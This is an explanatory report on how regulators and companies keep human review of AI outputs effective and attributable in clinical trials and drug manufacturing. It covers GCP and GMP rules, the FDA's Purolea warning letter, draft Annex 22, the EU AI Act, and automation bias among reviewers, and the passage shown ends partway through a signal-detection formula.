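# Human oversight of AI outputs in regulated research: keeping decisions attributable and review effective over time

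## Where AI outputs enter regulated research and who answers for them

Regulated research is research that must meet binding rules on the quality of its conduct and records, and whose files government inspectors can check. Clinical trials of medicines are the main case. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. The regulator relies on data that others collected, mostly in hospitals its staff have never visited, and the rules exist to give it good reason to trust that data. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for some of the sorting, ranking, flagging and drafting in this work, and they expect a named person to check the result and take responsibility for what is done with it.

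### What makes research "regulated"

The industry calls these rules GxP, short for "good practice", with the x standing for the field. Good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials in people, good laboratory practice (GLP) covers laboratory safety studies, good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers production, and good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) covers the monitoring of drug safety. One trial can fall under several of them. For example, a trial run under GCP must use tablets made under GMP.

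The central text for clinical trials is ICH E6(R3), the good clinical practice (GCP) guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. The current European edition is EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Its principles and first annex took effect in July 2025, and a second annex follows in January 2027. The FDA released its final version in September 2025 (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). Most of the guideline's provisions are worded as "should", and their legal force comes from national law.

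Many of the rules concern records, because an inspector may arrive years after the nurse who took a blood pressure reading has left, and must be able to reconstruct what happened from the file alone. Under EMA's text, source records (the first record of an observation) should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Anyone who changes an entry should leave the original visible and, where necessary, explain the change. Sponsors and investigators keep the essential records and provide them to regulators, monitors, auditors or ethics committees on request. The most important of these requirements for AI is that records be attributable, which means that a reader can trace a decision from the record to the person who made it, with the time and the reason. A label that software adds to the file does not meet this requirement until the file also records a person's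 decision about it.

### Who decides what

| Role | Who this is | Decisions they own |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The company or institution that takes responsibility for the trial | The trial's design, which sites and contractors take part, which departures from the protocol count as important, whether the trial goes on |
| Contract research organisation (CRO) | A firm that does some or all of the sponsor's trial work for a fee | Day-to-day choices within the tasks that a written agreement transfers to it |
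| Investigator | The person, usually a doctor, in charge at a hospital or clinic (a "site") | Participants' trial-related medical care, and the first judgement on whether a medical event is serious and whether the medicine may have caused it |
| Monitor | The person who checks a site's work for the sponsor, often with the title of clinical research associate | What to examine at the site and which discrepancies to raise |
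| Quality unit | Sponsor or CRO staff who stand apart from the trial team | Which processes to audit, and whether a correction is good enough |
| Ethics committee | An independent panel, in the United States an institutional review board | Whether the trial may start, must change first, or loses its approval |

A sponsor may transfer any or all of its activities to a CRO, but under EMA's text it keeps ultimate responsibility for them. Any activity the agreement does not specifically transfer stays with the sponsor. Investigators likewise keep ultimate responsibility for tasks they delegate to site staff, and they record who received each task.

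The guideline sets this rule for people and firms. It seems natural to extend it to software, since a sponsor that cannot pass responsibility to a contractor with its own staff and quality system can hardly pass it to a program. It is less settled how sponsors, sites and software vendors should divide the practical duties. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Clinical Research* project at the MRCT Center, an academic centre on trial policy, convened a task force with the trial-services company WCG Clinical in February 2026, and one of its aims is to develop those responsibilities.

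### Four places where AI outputs arise

An output here is whatever the tool produces for a person to act on. Tools that sort safety reports have the longest record. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators, companies and academics together, surveyed the field in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). It found that some organisations have used AI since at least the 2010s to find duplicate reports of the same event. The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some pharmaceutical companies routinely use automated triage, in which software decides which incoming reports a person should see first. Much of the remaining work was still experimental. A safety specialist reads the report next to the tool's label and accepts or corrects the label. Most of the published experience concerns medicines already on the market, and CIOMS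 names clinical trial cases as an example of a high-risk context.

For choosing trial sites, the AI output is instead a ranking. A tool scores hospitals on, for example, how many suitable patients they are likely to recruit, and the sponsor's staff pick from the list. The sponsor must still make sure that each investigator is qualified and has the resources to do the work. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) reports that experts at a January 2026 meeting counted site optimisation among the low-risk operational uses that sponsors could act on at once. That rating is fair as far as delay is concerned, but less obviously fair when it comes to who ends up in the trial, because the choice of hospitals affects the choice of patients and, under GCP, participants should represent the people the medicine is for. Errors in a ranking are also hard to see, because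 staff look closely at the top twenty hospitals and never consider a good one that the tool wrongly ranked eightieth.

The argument for tools that flag anomalous data is that trials collect more data than any monitor reads. The average protocol for a phase 3 trial, a large late-stage trial, collected about 5.96 million data points in 2025, up 67% in five years, according to research by Tufts University and the industry group TransCelerate that Buntz (2026) cites in *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns*. Buntz describes a monitoring tool from the software company Medable that compares a trial's separate systems. It might report that a participant has started a new medication while the safety system shows no medical event to explain it. The monitor then decides whether to ask the site for an explanation. Data that the tool does not flag will probably get less attention than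 before, so the monitor also relies on the tool not to miss problems.

Drafting covers controlled documents, which have a version number, a named approver and a change history: protocols, consent forms, standard procedures and study reports. The tool writes, and the responsible author edits and approves. Drafting now extends to setting up the trial's software. *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025) records a meeting of a group convened by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), where staff of the company Lindus Health showed how AI agents turn a trial design into a working study configuration, including the rules that decide which form appears when. The agents work only in a test environment, and a person must review the configuration before anyone finalises or deploys it. The group wanted this review because slight differences in how a designer phrases a rule can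 change how the agents interpret it.

Review involves very different work in these four settings. Checking a label against a one-page report takes minutes, while checking a long draft for omissions can take most of the time the tool saved. Venu Mallarapu of the software company eClinical Solutions gave Buntz the industry's usual formula, "agent proposes and human disposes", and said he knew of no customer whose agents both process trial data and make decisions without human involvement. He sells such tools, so his account is informed but not independent.

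### How widely companies use these tools

All the recent figures come from surveys, and firms that sell software, services or advice to the industry produced most of them.

WCG surveyed 444 people in September and October 2025 for the *2025 CenterWatch AI Benchmarking Report* (WCG CenterWatch, 2025). In that survey, 52% of respondents from sponsors, 57% of those from service providers and 39% of those from sites said their organisation was at some stage of implementing AI, including pilots. Regular use was much rarer, at 21%, 19% and 9% respectively. The consultancy Bain surveyed 120 trial professionals for *Clinical Trials Face Persistent Challenges and New Opportunities* and found that 65% of sponsors and CROs were piloting AI tools and 16% were reshaping jobs and workflows around them. Most used AI in under a quarter of their studies.

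The trial-software company Medidata commissioned the research firm Everest Group to survey 200 senior decision makers at drug companies, biotech firms and CROs. *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (Medidata, 2026) reports that one-third of the organisations used AI in a handful or a majority of their trials, and that 82% of those using it in trial operations had done so for 18 months or less. Buntz reports a looser figure, from a poll not confined to trials, that 30% of organisations claimed to use AI across the whole enterprise. The poll was taken in April 2026 among roughly 300 life-science professionals at a conference of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group.

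The surveys used different questions and respondents, so their percentages do not match, but they all show that many organisations have started and few have long experience.

Medidata also reports that 63% of respondents mandate human oversight and 64.5% require legal and compliance review. The other 37% do not mandate oversight, or at least did not report doing so. A mandate shows that a company expects someone to check AI outputs, but not how often that person catches an error.

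### Three forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" can mean three quite different arrangements, which the minutes of a June 2025 CIOMS meeting list as in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command (CIOMS, 2025).

With a human in the loop, each output from the tool takes effect only after a person has approved or changed it. With a human on the loop, the system produces results by itself while a person supervises by checking results, watching error rates and stepping in when something looks wrong. A human in command has authority over the tool as a whole and decides whether to use it, for which purpose, and when to switch it off. A company can have different people in all three roles at once. It can also have someone in command but nobody examining outputs, and still describe the arrangement as human oversight.

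Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting concluded that human oversight remains necessary but that reviewing every output is not feasible at scale. They proposed sending people only the riskier or more uncertain outputs and using further AI agents to supervise the primary ones, though they cautioned that these agents add complexity and fragility. CIOMS describes a more gradual approach, starting with a high share of human review and then considering whether to reduce its frequency or depth as measured performance builds confidence. Review can also become less thorough for some items without anyone deciding that it should. eClinical's data-mapping tool displays its confidence in each result. Every item still goes to a person, but Buntz reports that reviewers spend more or less time on it depending on the confidence shown.

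### An example: 1,000 safety reports a month

A hypothetical sponsor is running several trials, and its sites send in 1,000 adverse-event reports a month. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the medicine caused it. An AI tool reads each report and labels it "serious" or "not serious". A safety physician on the sponsor's staff sees the report and the label, then accepts or changes the label. She is both the reviewer, who examines the output, and the decision owner, who answers for the result.

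"Serious" is a technical term here for events that kill, threaten life, put someone in hospital or prolong a stay, cause lasting disability or a birth defect, or are of comparable medical importance. Seriousness is different from severity, so a mild stroke that leads to a night in hospital is serious, while a severe headache that passes by evening usually is not. The investigator at the site has already made a first judgement, but one reason for the sponsor to look again is that a busy site can overlook a hospital admission mentioned halfway down a narrative.

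The physician is in the loop for every label. If she spends five minutes on each report, the work takes about 83 hours a month, roughly half a full-time job. If the sponsor instead let the labels take effect and asked her to check a sample of 50, she would be on the loop. The head of drug safety, who can withdraw the tool, is in command.

If she accepts a harmless event as serious, colleagues spend some time on an unnecessary assessment. Accepting a serious event as "not serious" can do much more harm, because the report joins the routine pile and the urgent steps do not begin. Serious, unexpected reactions that the medicine may have caused have to reach regulators within days, and ethics committees need to hear of them too. Meanwhile, other participants go on taking the medicine without information that might have led them to withdraw. The missed report may also be the third case of liver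 injury that would have revealed a pattern. CIOMS warns that misclassified events can delay or prevent the discovery of a safety problem. In its advice on repair, it gives the example of a seriousness tool that misses cases, where people might review every report the tool labelled non-serious until they understand the fault. For this sponsor, that could mean reviewing hundreds of reports a month.

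The physician's review can fail if she starts approving labels routinely, without weighing the report behind each one. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Review can also fail if she and her colleagues dispute individual labels only after they have caused trouble, with no standard agreed beforehand for settling who is right.

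## What regulators require of the human reviewer

If the physician in the example approves a label without weighing the report, the file will still show that she reviewed it. Several kinds of documents determine whether she has done what the law requires, and some are more binding than others. Statutes and regulations bind companies, and an agency can enforce them in court. Guidance describes one acceptable way to comply, and a company may use another if it can justify it. Drafts are not binding, although companies prepare for them.

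No binding rule specific to medicines research yet describes how a person should review an AI output, so regulators apply older rules on responsibility, records and quality. The most direct example comes from manufacturing, where the FDA has told a company in writing what it did wrong.

### The warning letter to Purolea

FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drug products, in October 2025. According to FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents produced drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which specify what a product must contain and how staff must make it.

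The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed products without first doing process validation, the studies that show a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The firm said it had not known the law required process validation because, in FDA's retelling, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a binding rule that makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that bears on a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule predates AI tools by decades and applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft. FDA accepted that a firm may use AI to help write documents. Purolea's violation was failing to review the output for accuracy and compliance. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be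 reviewed and cleared" by an authorised person in its quality unit.

Purolea's answer about process validation shows why such a review requires more than careful reading. Even if everything the agents wrote had been accurate, a reviewer who relied on the same agents to learn the rules would still have missed the absent step. Reviewers need to know from another source which steps the rules require.

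The AI passage is a small part of the letter. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, did not properly test its ingredients, and sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA would very probably have acted even if the firm had never used AI, so the letter is poor evidence that over-reliance alone leads to enforcement.

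Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, said that an expert from the quality unit must review and authorise any AI output before anyone acts on it, and that FDA will treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. His remarks, quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, repeat an earlier point in general terms. That makes the earlier point better evidence of how the agency reads its rules.

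### How far the letter carries over to trials

Part 211 covers the manufacture of finished drugs, including the tablets used in later-phase trials, but not the conduct of the trials. US trials come under other binding rules, mainly 21 CFR part 312, which have no direct equivalent of part 211's quality unit, which must approve every procedure. Investigators, sponsors and ethics committees are each responsible for some of the decisions in a trial. If a quality unit had to clear all their AI outputs, it would be checking medical judgements that it may not be qualified to make.

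FDA's reasoning on responsibility also applies well to part 312, which places its duty on the sponsor just as part 211 places its duty on the manufacturer. The sponsor must promptly review all the safety information it receives about its drug, from any source. A sponsor that missed a cluster of liver injuries could hardly defend itself by explaining that its software had labelled the reports "not serious", which would be Purolea's answer in another setting.

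The letter is a much weaker guide to review methods. FDA wrote to one firm about documents that its quality unit had to approve anyway, and described no procedure for reviewing thousands of short classifications. A warning letter states the agency's position and gives the firm a chance to correct the problem. Other companies will study it closely, but it does not create a rule for them.

### What good clinical practice requires

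ICH E6(R3) is guidance, and its legal weight varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, federal regulations set the binding duties, and FDA publishes the guideline as a recommended way to conduct a trial. The European Union goes further, because its Clinical Trials Regulation obliges sponsors and investigators to follow the principles of good clinical practice and to take appropriate account of the ICH guidelines. Even there, EMA's text allows other approaches to the provisions in its annexes if the company justifies them and they achieve the purpose of the principles.

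The guideline is meant to be "media neutral", so that companies can use different technologies under the same principles. Its general provisions for computerised systems therefore apply to AI tools, and its provisions on oversight, training and responsibility apply to the people who use them.

The sponsor's oversight should ensure that the trial's processes and data are good enough to protect participants and support reliable results. The sponsor should match the extent of its oversight to the trial's complexity and risks, consider how its decisions affect participants and the results, and make sure that problems reach someone who can act on them in time. Galio describes the same idea in terms of "critical to quality" factors, with a company concentrating its controls on the data that matter most. For example, a wrong seriousness label deserves closer attention than an awkward sentence in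 a training slide.

This is harder when the sponsor delegates work. The sponsor in the example might hire a CRO to process its safety reports, and the CRO might license the classifier from a software company. The sponsor is still responsible for work that the CRO subcontracts, so it needs enough information to oversee both firms. It has to find out whether the CRO uses a classifier, what evidence supports it, and who reads the reports. Galio expects sponsors to prioritize keeping thorough records of their decisions and reasoning, and considers this especially important when they outsource tasks. Even if a contract required "human review" without giving the sponsor a way to check it, the sponsor would still be responsible for the work.

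The provisions on computerised systems first require that everyone's responsibilities for a system be clear and documented. The responsible party should validate the system before use by showing that it does what its users need. The amount of validation needed depends on the system's purpose, the importance of the data and the possible harm to participants or results. Users need training, later changes need validation in proportion to risk, and periodic review may be appropriate.

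Hospitals can take on these duties too. According to *Data governance*, Bregnhoj's (2025) slides for an EMA event, an investigator or institution that brings in a system specifically for clinical trials should address the same requirements proportionately. A hospital that buys an AI tool solely to search its records for trial candidates would fit that description.

These provisions cover the software and the person separately. A sponsor can hold a validation report for the classifier and a training certificate for the physician without knowing how often she corrects the label when the classifier is wrong. An inspector could reasonably ask about this under the general duty of oversight, but the guideline does not specifically require the sponsor to measure it.

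### The joint principles and EMA's own papers

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) is two pages long, and each principle is a sentence or two. In *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, the law firm McGuireWoods calls the principles "not formal industry guidance", though it expects guidance to follow from them.

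Principle 8 adds the most to the rules on trials. Under it, companies should assess the performance of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", in proportion to risk. For the safety classifier, that means testing the physician and the tool together. Suppose the tool correctly identifies 95 of 100 serious events. Testing the software alone would not show what matters for participants: how many of the other five the physician catches, and whether she wrongly changes any of the 95.

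Principle 2 calls for oversight in proportion to the context of use (the tool's role and scope) and the model's risk. Other principles cover GxP compliance, traceable documentation, scheduled monitoring, and plain information for users about a tool's limitations. None of the ten requires a person to review each output.

The principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence on medicines, from laboratory studies to manufacturing. This includes AI used for safety classification or to flag anomalous trial data. The principles less clearly cover a program that ranks hospitals or drafts a procedure, because it affects the evidence only indirectly, but a sponsor could still sensibly apply them to it.

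EMA had already addressed the subject alone in its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which covers the whole life of a medicine. It opened consultation on the draft in July 2023 and adopted a final version in 2024. The paper is advisory. It calls for close human supervision when AI drafts product information, and for quality review of the generated text before a company submits it, because language models can produce plausible errors.

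More specific guidance for trials is still some way off. The EMA's notes of a meeting with industry on 4 February 2026 list planned guidance on AI in clinical development and a question-and-answer document on drug safety (EMA, 2026). A concept paper is due to come before the full draft of the clinical development guidance. A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would require the agency to produce AI guidance across research, trials and manufacturing.

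Industry associations at the meeting wanted templates, checklists and examples of acceptable evidence. The regulators cautioned that guidance could only be so detailed. They said that many questions depend on context and that sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for compliant practice. That is a fair answer to a request for rules covering every tool, but companies still don't know how much human review an inspector will accept.

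### Draft Annex 22 and the monitored reviewer

The most precise European provisions on human review are in *Annex 22*, a draft chapter on AI for the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which inspectors use when they examine factories. EMA's inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspection authorities. The draft covers models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It does not cover the conduct of clinical trials.

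Section 3.3 covers models that inform a human operator's decision. If the company has reduced its testing of such a model, it should state the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5, the company should keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how far the company has tested the model, it may need to have every output reviewed or tested under a set procedure.

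In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari interprets these clauses as allowing a company to test its model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer as part of the process. He considers overseeing the reviewer harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

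Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, finds the same inverse relationship and points to a difficulty in section 4.3, which requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau argues that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the work today. His article is an opinion piece and offers no survey to support the claim. The clause would still force a useful measurement, because a sponsor that applied it to trials would need to know how many serious events its physicians missed before the classifier was introduced.

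Under section 9.2 of the draft, companies should also consider whether to have the model mark an outcome "undecided" when its confidence is very low. People would then receive those cases, but not doubtful cases where the model's confidence was higher.

### The dispute over generative AI

The draft Annex 22 covers only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It excludes generative AI and large language models, which underlie most current drafting tools and agents, and states that companies should not use them in critical GMP applications. In non-critical work, qualified and trained staff would be responsible for making sure the outputs suit their intended use.

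Drapeau explains why such models fit the draft's requirements poorly. A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its reasoning is also generated output, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer. A model can assign a high probability to the next word even when the resulting statement is false, so a threshold for "undecided" may never trigger. The vendor may also change the model without the manufacturer's knowledge. These problems would be as serious for a trial sponsor as for a manufacturer.

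Companies objected to the exclusion. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. According to GMP-Publishing's *European GMP regulations*, one of the most significant themes was that the annex should not categorically prohibit particular technologies. Many respondents preferred rules based on risk and intended use, and industry associations made the same case at the February meeting with EMA.

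The agency responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group met in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the opening topic, regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models, to a speaker from the European drug industry's federation.

Much of the discussion concerned guardrails, technical controls meant to prevent or contain a model's errors. EMA's workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the agency's questions for outside experts: how much human oversight a company still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Since EMA put these questions to outside experts, it has probably not settled them itself.

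Annex 22 had no final text by early November 2026, and Bhandari's article of 4 November still describes it as a consultation draft. EMA told industry in February that it expected publication by the end of the year. Drapeau reports that the inspectors plan, according to their work plan, to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, so publication could come later. He takes the workshop as a sign that the exclusion may soften, but says this is his own reading of the agency's behaviour.

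### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding EU law for all sectors, and it describes the reviewer's position in more detail than any of the medicines texts. Its main duties on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

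Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor how the system works, keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The physician in the example, though competent to oversee the tool, would have little of the required authority if she could correct a label only with the consent of a manager whose target was faster processing.

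Most trial tools fall outside these two articles. Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare* describes two routes into the high-risk class, through products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and through the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Annex I does not include medicines law, so helping to develop a medicine does not by itself make a tool high-risk. Tools that classify safety reports, rank hospitals, monitor data for anomalies or help with drafting would ordinarily fall under neither route. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) likewise concludes that most AI applications in the life of a medicine will not be subject to the high-risk requirements.

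The exceptions are tools that come close to patient care. Software that reads a participant's scan and recommends a dose may count as a medical device, and as high-risk AI if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III covers a tool that triages emergency patients, even if a hospital also uses it to find trial candidates. The European Commission published draft guidelines with worked examples for device and drug companies, and took comments until 23 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that the guidelines add no obligations but show how regulators are likely to classify particular uses.

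Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A model that a sponsor builds to analyse one trial seems likely to qualify. It is doubtful that a commercial product that handles safety reports for both trials and marketed medicines would, because "sole purpose" is narrow and reporting side effects to a regulator is a legal duty as well as a scientific activity. Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing of an AI system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The doubt about the research exemption has little practical effect on whether Articles 14 and 26 apply to most trial tools, because those articles cover only high-risk systems and most trial tools are not in that class.

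The duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sponsor whose tool is a medical device should therefore plan for the later date.

### Must a person review every output?

The texts give different answers on how much a person has to check.

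| Text | Status in November 2026 | Reach into trials | Extent of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Binding | Manufacture of later-phase trial medicines | Quality unit approves or rejects every relevant procedure and specification |
| FDA's letter to Purolea | Agency position, addressed to one firm | By analogy | Any AI output in the firm's GMP work |
| ICH E6(R3), in EMA's edition | Guidance, of which EU law requires sponsors to take account | Direct | In proportion to risk |
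| Joint principles of EMA and FDA | Non-binding | AI that generates or analyses evidence | In proportion to risk and context of use |
| Annex 22, from PIC/S | Draft | None directly | Up to every output, depending on criticality and model testing |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, but not yet applicable | High-risk tools only | Capable overseers with power to override, no fixed share of outputs |

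One argument for checking every output is that FDA's phrase "any output" is broad, and neither the letter nor Davis, who repeated the phrase, made an exception for reliable tools. Another is attribution. If a record names a physician who never looked at the decision, it shows who was on duty rather than who decided. For trial safety reports, US rules also require sponsors to review all safety information, so a sponsor that let software dispose of most reports would have to argue that processing by a program counts as review.

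Those who favour less review can point out that the firm FDA wrote to had no evidence that its tool worked and, it seems, nobody qualified to check it. A National Law Review article raises the possibility of a "reasonable basis" standard, under which tools validated as more reliable would need less review. The article suggests that this could encourage innovation, but does not claim that FDA has adopted it. It predicts that until FDA clarifies the point, quality staff will have little reason to reduce review, because they could be held responsible for violations.

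European texts give this side more support. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* summarises Annex 22 and refers to procedures for human review "when necessary". The draft annex makes review of every output depend on criticality and testing. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that existing manufacturing rules are flexible enough to allow AI, provided a company can justify and govern it like any other control. The firm advises drug companies, so its view is a good indication of how industry will argue.

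In the ingredients section of the Purolea letter, FDA faulted the firm for relying on suppliers' certificates of analysis without periodically establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The relevant rule, 21 CFR 211.84, lets a manufacturer accept a supplier's results for much of the testing if it periodically checks their reliability and performs at least one identity test itself. US manufacturing law therefore already allows less checking where reliability has been verified, though some checking is always required. FDA has not applied that reasoning to AI, and a supplier's test of a chemical is easier to verify than a judgement about a medical narrative.

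A company could also review every output, as FDA demands, and still miss a serious fault. Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool classified deviations, which are departures from manufacturing procedures, by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. When the company later compared results by site, it found that one packaging site had never received a high-risk rating, though some of its deviations should have. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which the packaging reports did not contain. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is believable.

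Sampling may not be safe, however. In the example of 1,000 safety reports a month, suppose that 200 are serious and the tool recognises 98% of them, with no false alarms. The tool would label 804 reports "not serious", including four that are serious. If the physician reads a random 50 of those 804, she has less than a one in four chance of seeing any of the four. Over many months, the sample would help her estimate the tool's error rate. But it would do little to protect the participants whose serious events were missed this month, or to help the sponsor meet its duty to report serious, unexpected reactions on time.

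Under the current texts, how much the reviewer must check depends on the kind of output. Where a rule already requires someone to approve a document, as with Purolea's specifications, that person has to review each one, even if the tool has a good record. No text requires a monitor to open every data point that an anomaly detector leaves unflagged, and no monitor could do so. Safety labels lie between the two. A sponsor could probably defend a shorter check of obviously serious cases, since those go on to urgent assessment anyway. It would need much stronger evidence to stop reading reports labelled "not serious", because nobody is likely to catch a mistake there later.

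FDA told Purolea to review its AI-generated documents to make sure they were accurate and compliant. This defines the duty by its result, so even a full review does not have to mean reading every word at the same pace. A company may choose an efficient method, but it is still responsible for the errors that method misses.

The FDA may still become more specific. Its drug centre published a list of planned guidance in February 2026, and a 2025 draft on the credibility of AI models is still unfinished. However, *The FDA was all in on AI* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Under an executive order, the agency now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so searches for new guidance will need both terms.

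## How review becomes routine acceptance

A company can require a person to review every output and find, a year later, that the reviewer approves almost everything without checking it. This can happen even if nobody decides to review less carefully. In her first weeks with the tool, the safety physician from the earlier example might read each report in full before looking at the label. By the end of the year, she might look at the label first, skim the report for anything that plainly contradicts it, and approve.

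Several causes combine to make a reviewer's acceptance routine. The tool's labels are nearly always right, so checking seldom turns up an error, and people often miss errors that are rare. As reports pile up, she has less time for each one. She sees the tool's label before she has formed her own view. Eventually she may be out of practice at classifying reports unaided.

The experiments that best isolate these causes come from clinical care, mostly doctors reading scans, and from laboratory search tasks. The same causes probably affect the review of safety reports, but the numerical results do not apply there because a safety report is a page of text.

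### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished two ways people rely too much on machines in a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. Complacency is a general tendency to rely on automated advice, while automation bias is adopting that advice without verifying it independently. They traced both to the way people divide limited attention.

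Suppose the tool has labelled a report "not serious", although the report mentions a night in hospital halfway down the page. A complacent physician reads too lightly to notice the hospital stay. A physician with automation bias may notice it and still accept the label, assuming the tool has taken it into account. More reading time would help the physician who missed the hospital stay but would do little for the one who saw it and deferred to the tool. The file would not show which had happened, because in both cases the physician approved the wrong label.

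### A run of correct outputs

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports a month, the tool labels 804 "not serious", and four of those labels are wrong. At five minutes each, the 804 reports take 67 hours to read. If the physician catches every error, she makes one correction about every 17 hours. She has roughly a one in three chance of reading 200 of these reports in a row without seeing a wrong label.

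A long run of correct labels is evidence that the tool is good, but weaker evidence than it seems. If someone checks *n* independent outputs and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 correct labels, the error rate could still be one in 100, which for this sponsor would mean eight missed serious events a month. The run also counts as evidence only if she would have noticed an error. Once she starts to skim, she will see fewer errors even if the tool makes just as many.

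The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) came across this problem in its AI Airlock, a programme where it works with developers of AI medical devices to see how current rules fit their products. In its report on the second phase, which had seven products, the agency writes that when a system is consistently accurate and people become familiar with it, they "may trend toward applying less scrutiny" to its outputs (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). It concludes that human oversight may not work as a fixed safety control, and that manufacturers who rely on it should monitor how it changes over the device's life.

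The finding rests on case studies and on what people said in workshops. One product, TORTUS, turns speech in medical consultations into written notes. It achieved a precision score of 0.989 in real use, or roughly one error in 90. Workshop delegates said that users may look less closely at a product that performs this well, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A discussion of an NHS England tool that summarises patients' discharge records also raised the possibility that reviewers would check less thoroughly even though the system had not changed. Nobody at the Airlock measured how far scrutiny fell, or over what period. The report concerns medical devices rather than trials, and MHRA states that it is not formal guidance. It is still useful to a sponsor because it shows that a regulator now expects companies to think about the problem.

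### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Before the sponsor introduced the tool, one in five of the reports the physician read was serious. Now she has to find the serious cases among the reports that the tool labels "not serious", where one in 201 is serious.

Even experts who are trying hard are bad at spotting problems that are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms with known outcomes to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed at about 1% of the cases its 14 radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were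 found by all six laboratory readers.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. Researchers have found the same effect in tightly controlled tasks. In one simulation of airport baggage screening, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

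Someone who misses more targets may have become worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Let *H* be the share of real targets that a person reports and *F* the share of harmless items that the person reports by mistake. Then:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
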